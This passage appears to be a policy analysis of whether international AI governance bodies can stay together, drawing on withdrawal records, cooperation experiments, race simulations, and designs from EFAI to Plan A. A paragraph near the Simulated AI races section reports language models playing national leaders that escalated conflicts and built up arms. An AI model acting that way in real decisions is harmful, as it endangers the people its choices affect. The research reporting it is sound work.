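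Between 40% and about half of the states that leave an international organisation eventually return, depending on the study. The United States had rejoined six of the 12 organisations it left between 1919 and 2011. The shortest gap between announcing its departure and returning was five years, at the International Labour Organization, and the median was 14. Unlike an organisation that sets labour standards, a joint AI laboratory probably could not wait that long for a member to return.

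### When a departure is fatal

Most international organisations that die do so without any member having formally withdrawn. In their 2024 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found an earlier withdrawal in only 7% of deaths, and only about 13% of withdrawals were ever followed by the organisation's death. Neither withdrawals in general nor the number or share of members leaving significantly raised the risk of death in the following year. An earlier version of the study, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, found that a larger share did raise the risk, so the result on share deserves little weight.

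Which state leaves seems to matter more. A founding member's exit multiplied an organisation's risk of death by about five, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 20. Founders may leave because an organisation is already failing. For example, several founders left an organisation of former French colonies in Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, while its members were quarrelling about its purpose and their ties to France. The organisation closed in 1985.

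The study reports the opposite for economically powerful states, whose exit is associated with longer survival. The estimate is so extreme that it implies almost no risk of death. Statistical models tend to produce such estimates when no organisation in a group died during the period counted, here the year after the exit. Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member did die. The study also reports that none of the 12 organisations the United States left ever died, but its own table includes the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which died in 1990.

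At an AI body, the United States would be both a founder and a powerful member. The study estimates the two effects separately, so it doesn't show which would be stronger. The individual cases are more informative. When the United States left UNIDO in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget, cut its staff and kept operating. But the International Bauxite Association, which represented countries that mined the ore used to make aluminium, collapsed after Australia announced in 1991 that it would leave. Australia produced 30% of the world's bauxite.

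UNIDO could do the same work on a smaller scale, but a producers' association has little purpose once a major producer is outside it. A network for exchanging safety findings is more like UNIDO, while a sole-developer body is more like the Bauxite Association because its value depends on no major actor developing frontier AI outside it.

These records also include very few states that left to win a race. The closest parallel may be the 1930s, when Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations while rearming or expanding. The League had 58 members at its height and 23 when it dissolved in 1946. Its collapse is one case among several hundred, so we can learn little about this kind of departure from averages across all organisations.

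### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the American government to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists 31 United Nations bodies and 35 others. Several conduct or assess scientific work, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, its counterpart for biodiversity, and the Inter-American Institute for Global Change Research. ITER and the International Atomic Energy Agency are not on the list.

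The US withdrawal is smaller than the list of 66 bodies suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only a handful of them on the list. Most of the other bodies listed are forums, funds or programmes. Some, such as the United Nations University, do not have states as members, so the United States had no membership to give up. The administration stayed in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes, and in the United Nations itself, where it has a veto.

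A dominant member therefore seems more likely to leave a body that it does not control and that offers little it cannot get elsewhere. This suggests that an AI scientific panel or exchange network that publishes its findings would be more likely to lose such a member than a laboratory that gives the United States a large vote, as in Forethought's plan.

One of the smaller entries, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, is closer to a joint AI laboratory. The United States and its partners created it in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills to other governments. Its clear security purpose and the United States' role as a founder did not protect it from a change of priorities in Washington. It is too soon to tell how many of the 66 bodies will suffer lasting damage, or whether a later president will rejoin them.

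### Cooperating to avoid a disaster

Experiments can isolate the effect of what states know about a danger, which records of past organisations cannot do. For *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. The students could pay into a common pool, and everyone in a group lost money if its pool fell short of a threshold. Before paying, they exchanged non-binding proposals and pledges.

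When the students knew the threshold, most groups reached it, and they did about as well even when they were unsure how large the loss would be. When they knew only that the threshold lay somewhere within a wide range, cooperation collapsed, even though they had still proposed ambitious targets.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten states each decide how many units of restraint to contribute, and each unit lowers the contributing state's payoff by 1. If the total is too low, a disaster lowers every state's payoff by 20. Suppose the total is just high enough to prevent the disaster, and one state considers contributing one unit less.

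| What states know about the safe total | Saving from one unit less | Expected loss to that state | Can restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 100 | 1 | 20 | Yes |
| It is between 95 and 105 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| It is between 50 and 150 | 1 | 0.2 | No |

In the last row, each unit changes the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, so a state saves more by cutting back than it expects to lose. All ten states reason this way, although each would be better off by 5 if they all contributed 15 units and guaranteed safety. Uncertainty about the damage does not have this effect. If the damage could be anywhere from 10 to 30, the average is still 20, and a state that caused the disaster by saving one unit would still be worse off.

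In this example, restraint can last only if the range is less than 20 units wide. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in a second experiment, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its developers lose control of it, or whether there is a single threshold. Governments could therefore agree that superintelligence might be catastrophic and still each conclude that one more training run will probably be harmless. A treaty can set an exact limit on computing power, but crossing it would not in itself cause a disaster, so other members would have to punish violations.

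Research that located the danger more precisely would make restraint easier, which is a good argument for a joint safety laboratory. But the benefit might come late, since in the example, narrowing the range from 100 units to 50 changes nothing. With an incentive to race, the range would have to be narrower still. If each unit of restraint lost a state another 0.5 in advantage over its rivals, the range would have to be below about 13 units. The students had no such incentive, since nobody in their groups could gain anything by being first to break a pledge.

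### Voting to create a body with penalties

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl tested whether people would set up an enforcer for themselves. Participants in groups of four first chose whether to join an organisation. Those who joined then voted on whether to create it, and a single "no" blocked it. Once created, the organisation penalised any member who failed to contribute fully to a common project, but it had no power over participants who had not joined.

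Suppose each of the four players has 20 tokens, and every token contributed pays 0.4 to each player. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. An organisation of all four gives each player 32. An organisation of three gives its members 24 each, while the outsider gets 24 from the project and keeps 20 tokens, for a total of 44. Purely self-interested players should accept an organisation of three, because 24 is more than 20. The treaty models predict this kind of small coalition.

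Participants created organisations fairly frequently and earned more when they did, but they were much less willing to go ahead if somebody was going to free ride, and often refused. As a result, most of the organisations that formed included everyone. Governments might likewise reject an AI body that left out a major rival, even if membership would benefit them. Requiring all the leading states to join could then both reassure members and remove the unfairness that leads people to vote no. However, the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the AI problem, because its penalties were automatic and no member could become powerful enough to ignore them.

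### Simulated AI races

Role-playing games add the rivalry that these experiments leave out. In Intelligence Rising, four teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Teams choose policies and divide their research effort, secretly if they wish. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. They do not count how often cooperation arose, reporting only that a "few games" produced an agreement to slow down or jointly develop the most advanced AI. Defections were common in those games, usually by at least one team with substantial research capacity. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety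 concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Teams regularly stole model weights or research secrets, and a change of party in the White House often wrecked earlier agreements. The facilitators came to believe that rivals also need a guarantee that each will keep its own system of government, no matter who develops the technology first. A shared body that promised only money or access to models would not provide that guarantee.

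The evidence for these findings is thin, consisting mainly of the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. At least 39 games included some players with expert knowledge, but most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose these limits and also note that players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, which may reflect how Western players imagine China more than how Beijing would act.

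The rules encourage racing too. Teams have their own victory conditions, and companies pull ahead unless governments act early. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it wants to cheat, which suggests the idea to players who might not have considered it. The game also has a last turn, after which nobody can punish a betrayal. Players who know the game is about to end have the same reason to cheat as states whose agreement is about to expire.

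Role-play is therefore better at revealing possible moves than at estimating how likely they are. A negotiator who has watched a trailing team attack a data centre may plan for that danger, even without knowing its probability. To learn whether inspections make agreements last, researchers would have to run the same game many times, with and without inspectors, and assign players at random. The 43 games were not designed to make this comparison.

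Language models could make that many repetitions practical. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms against one another. Those models are now old, and the game was about war rather than an AI agreement. Newer models may play better, but their choices would still depend on their training and instructions. Running the same game a thousand times could show very precisely how a model tends to play and still give a wrong prediction of what a government would do.

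## Existing and proposed AI bodies put to the tests

Governments had begun to set up international AI bodies by December 2026, and their agreements are better evidence of their intentions than any simulation. So far they have chosen arrangements that leave them free to race, and the designs that would stop a race are still only proposals.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Seven European countries launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026. Its founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, it will do research that takes too long for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have.

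The 800 million euros of private money comes from partners that include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German supermarket group, and the American chip maker AMD. The countries plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 processors running around the clock. If they were all H100s, they could perform nearly 3 × 10^26 operations a year by Parshall's arithmetic, but would make up only about 0.06% of the world's frontier AI chips.

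Much of this is still a plan. Paperjam's *IA* reports that each country's exact commitment remains open, and according to Telecompaper, the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The Commission has promised to speed up approval of its legal form, a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium. The 2022 law that created this form requires at least three member countries, so four of the seven could leave without ending the consortium. An assembly of members makes the decisions, but the Commission can veto decisions on activities that central EU programmes help to fund. The law leaves exit terms to each consortium's statutes.

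EFAI also has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish AI research institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). How the governments will vote matters more than the committee. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, wrote about an earlier Franco-German plan in *Frontier AI Initiative*. It advised against governing by consensus and called for a board with both technical and political members.

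#### Why racing may hold it together

A member that left EFAI would face the same American and Chinese competitors with less computing power. The incentive to race therefore encourages members to stay, though it would encourage them to leave a body that included both superpowers. President Macron left little doubt that the purpose was to compete when he told the Paris conference that Europeans had to accelerate and "can win this race", as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports.

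Free riding is a more likely problem, because EFAI's founders want it to practise open science. Suppose the laboratory costs 14, seven countries split the cost equally, and each values the results at 5. Each pays 2 and has a net gain of 3. A country that left could still read the results and gain 5, and the other six would keep paying because they would still gain about 2.7 each. To keep countries from leaving, membership has to bring each one private advantages worth at least 2, such as computing time, jobs or a say in the choice of research. Members will therefore probably compete over sites and staff, as Euratom's members did.

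An EFAI member has little to break except its promise of computing time, which would be about 14 million hours a year if split equally. Public supercomputers have other users, and a government that delivered only 10 million hours would please its own scientists at once, while all seven members shared the loss. The statutes could discourage this by tying each member's access to the hours it delivers.

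The laboratory's durability is harder to judge. It is expected to open in the same quarter that France elects Macron's successor. France also has the most obvious alternative to the laboratory in Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of frontier models. The project aims to reduce dependence on American providers but will probably still run on American-designed chips, so Washington could hurt it by restricting exports.

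### Safety institutes and the Paris Call

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. Members exchange testing methods and try them out together. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta lets anyone download, so no company had to grant them special access.

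The network has survived a change in the politics of AI. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It could adapt easily because no member had promised to limit anything. A treaty with a fixed ceiling on training would have forced the new American administration to choose between obeying it and leaving.

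Members can cheat only by withholding findings. If an institute discovered that an unreleased model from a domestic company could help someone build a weapon, its government might prefer to tell nobody, and the other members would have no way of knowing.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

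A company can hardly break a promise to allow testing where appropriate if it decides what is appropriate. The alerts are a more serious commitment, because a company that reports an accident embarrasses itself and helps its competitors avoid the same mistake. Suppose each of the ten companies has one accident, and reporting it is worth −2 to that company and 0.5 to each of the other nine. If all ten report, each gains 9 × 0.5 − 2 = 2.5. But a company that stays silent while the other nine report gains 4.5.

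Excluding silent companies from the alerts would change this. A silent company would lose nine alerts, worth 4.5 in total, so it would report as long as it thought the chance of exposure was above about 44%. But a members-only alert service would also keep warnings from Google and Meta, which could then repeat accidents that the signatories already understood. So perhaps a group should share safety information with outsiders, even when reserving it for members would help hold the group together.

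### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with its headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. Three days earlier, the White House had published a plan to export American AI systems to its allies.

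Developing countries would risk little by joining such a body, but they may also gain little. Chinese developers already publish many of their models for anyone to download, so Beijing would need to offer something scarcer, such as computing time, training or finance. Countries could also join without giving up their American suppliers. Each state had to pick one bloc in the earlier example, but a middle-sized country that can belong to both has a good reason to play them off against each other. These arrangements would not slow China's own laboratories.

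Reports conflict on what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed about AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Six months later, neither government had signed the Paris Call. Earlier talks suggest how fragile such diplomacy is. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but held no second round before President Biden left office. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

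Even regular talks would have a limited effect on a race. In the stag hunt table, a state that plans to race gets 4 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants its rival to hold back, so it has every reason to make the same promises as an honest state. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990. Talks are more useful for exchanging things the other side can check, such as a test that makes a model behave dangerously. If one government doubts the danger, such evidence could do more than a promise to bring about a mutual pause, which a single sceptic can prevent.

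### Designs that would restrain members

#### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues would place all advanced AI development in one highly secure institution, MAGIC, and divide the benefits equitably among its signatories. An equal share is a more reasonable offer to a leading state that wants the products of advanced AI than to one that wants power. Influence over what the most powerful AI does is scarce, so if twenty members divided it equally, each would get 5%. A state that thought it had a 40% chance of winning a race safely would refuse. But if MAGIC's AI designed a new drug, all twenty could use it, and the leader would lose only sales.

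A single site would also create a custody problem, because its host country could seize it. The American consultants of 1946 wanted to spread nuclear plants among the major powers for this reason. MAGIC's members would respond to a defection by restricting chips, but Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave the detailed rules for enforcing the ban to others. Whether the design passes the compliance test would depend on those rules.

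#### Forethought's coalition

Forethought's plan for a coalition of nine democracies is far more specific. Major decisions would need the support of six founders, so any four could block one. The United States would control most ordinary decisions, and its allies would gain access and profits they could not expect from racing alone.

The rule that each founder could shut down any data centre protects the allies against an American takeover, but it also makes the project easier to stop by accident or as a bargaining tactic. If each founder had a 2% chance per year of using this power in a dispute, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 17% in one year and 60% over five. Requiring two founders to act together would cut the annual chance to about 1% if their decisions were independent. They would not be fully independent, because a quarrel with Washington would probably involve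 several allies at once. A two-founder rule still looks worthwhile, since an actual American seizure would alarm more than one ally.

The plan does much less about China, which could join only as a later member. Unless it joined, China would have the same reasons to sabotage the project as it would a purely American one.

#### The Centre for Future Generations' CERN for AI

*Building CERN for AI* (2025), CFG's own larger design, proposes that European countries build trustworthy general-purpose AI together, with membership tiers that let in partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. CFG put the cost at 30 to 35 billion euros for the first three years, about thirty times EFAI's initial funding. Members would not have to stop their own companies from racing, so they would have little to gain by cheating. A country that left would lose access to the laboratory's computing power.

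Funding would cause more trouble. If members paid as they do at CERN, Germany would owe a fifth, or 6 to 7 billion euros over three years. CFG wants decisions made faster than consensus allows, which is sensible in a field that moves this quickly, but Germany could then lose a vote on how to spend that money. Weighted voting would reassure Germany but worry the smaller members. The seven EFAI governments have chosen a much cheaper version, which avoids the problem but makes them unlikely to catch the leading companies.

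#### The 2025 draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts large training runs and dangerous AI research. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. By the same proportion used for Parshall's figures, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly exceed that limit.

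Scher and colleagues take defection more seriously than most designers do. Under their proposal, members could respond to a dangerous project with anything from trade restrictions to disabling its facilities, even if the country responsible had never joined. This might work against a small country, but the United States and China would have trouble making such threats credible to each other.

Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that better algorithms or new methods could weaken it. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest part to verify, because a few people can develop an idea without using a monitored facility until they test it. They also accepted that the political will did not exist. A year later, even the Paris Call set no common limits on risk.

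#### Plan A

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is the basis for the three-year pause in Gan's model. Under the plan, each rival keeps its own models, so neither has to trust a joint laboratory with them, and each can restart if the other cheats. This is more acceptable to the leader than MAGIC's custody arrangement, but it leaves both rivals with the means to race fast.

A fixed end date usually encourages cheating as it approaches, but in Gan's example a follower that cheated late in the pause would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. The dangerous period is therefore the middle of the pause. Extending the pause at the last moment would bring the danger back, since a follower would again have time to overtake the leader.

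### A laboratory or an inspectorate?

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for red lines and an inspection agency before any joint laboratory. The example of EFAI partly supports this argument. France promoted both the Paris Call and EFAI within a month, and the money went to EFAI, the laboratory. Voters and companies can see what they gain from a laboratory, but a successful inspectorate produces no visible result.

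Money is a weak objection, however. Private commitments to EFAI total 160 million euros a year, roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget provides for nuclear inspections worldwide. Governments could afford both EFAI and an inspectorate. But they don't have permission to enter one another's data centres, which an inspectorate would need, and cancelling EFAI would not get it for them.

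Supporters of a laboratory can reply that inspectors need one. The consultants who designed the Atomic Development Authority in 1946 feared that inspectors who did no research would miss new ways of cheating, and AI methods change faster than nuclear ones. A laboratory could also offer a benefit only to members, which an inspectorate does not. For example, it could let only countries that accept inspection use its computers.

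This reply works for smaller countries but not for the United States and China, which already have plenty of computing power and would not open their most sensitive sites for a little more. It also does not justify a laboratory that races to build the strongest models, because each breakthrough would make leaving more attractive. The strongest argument is for a joint safety laboratory attached to an inspection agency, which would develop the tests that inspectors use. The Future of Life Institute would instead pair its inspection agency with a frontier training facility, which would attract members more strongly but give them more to take with them if they left.

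The table compares all ten bodies and designs. Plan A appears as Gan models it.

| Body and type | Members | What each gives up | Members-only benefit | Monitoring | Penalty | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI (joint laboratory) | Seven EU countries | Computing time | Jobs and a say in research | Little needed | Left to its statutes | Free riding on open results |
| Safety-institute network (exchange) | Ten founders, without China | Some test results | Partners' unpublished findings | None | None | Access to company models |
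| Paris Call (pledge) | Six countries and ten companies | Secrecy about accidents | Alerts, if kept private | Testing "where appropriate" | None | Absence of key developers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (exchange) | Any country, with China leading | Little | Training and technology | Little needed | Little needed | No restraint on China |
| US-China talks | Two | Nothing | None | None | None | Promises that prove nothing |
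| MAGIC (sole developer) | Any signatory | All other frontier work | Equitable share of benefits | Tracking of computing | Loss of chips | No reason for the leader to join |
| Forethought's coalition (sole developer) | Nine founders, then others | Separate frontier training | Votes, profits and models | Shared custody | Loss of trade, shutdown | China's likely response |
| CFG's CERN for AI (joint laboratory) | European countries and partners | Several billion euros from large members | Computing and models | Little needed | Loss of access | Cost and control of spending |
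| 2025 draft agreement (ban) | Led by the United States and China | Large training runs, some research | Trade in chips | Chip tracking and inspections | Sanctions, then force | Hidden research |
| Plan A (pause) | A leader and a follower | Three years of progress | None | Detection that must get faster | A resumed race | The middle of the pause |
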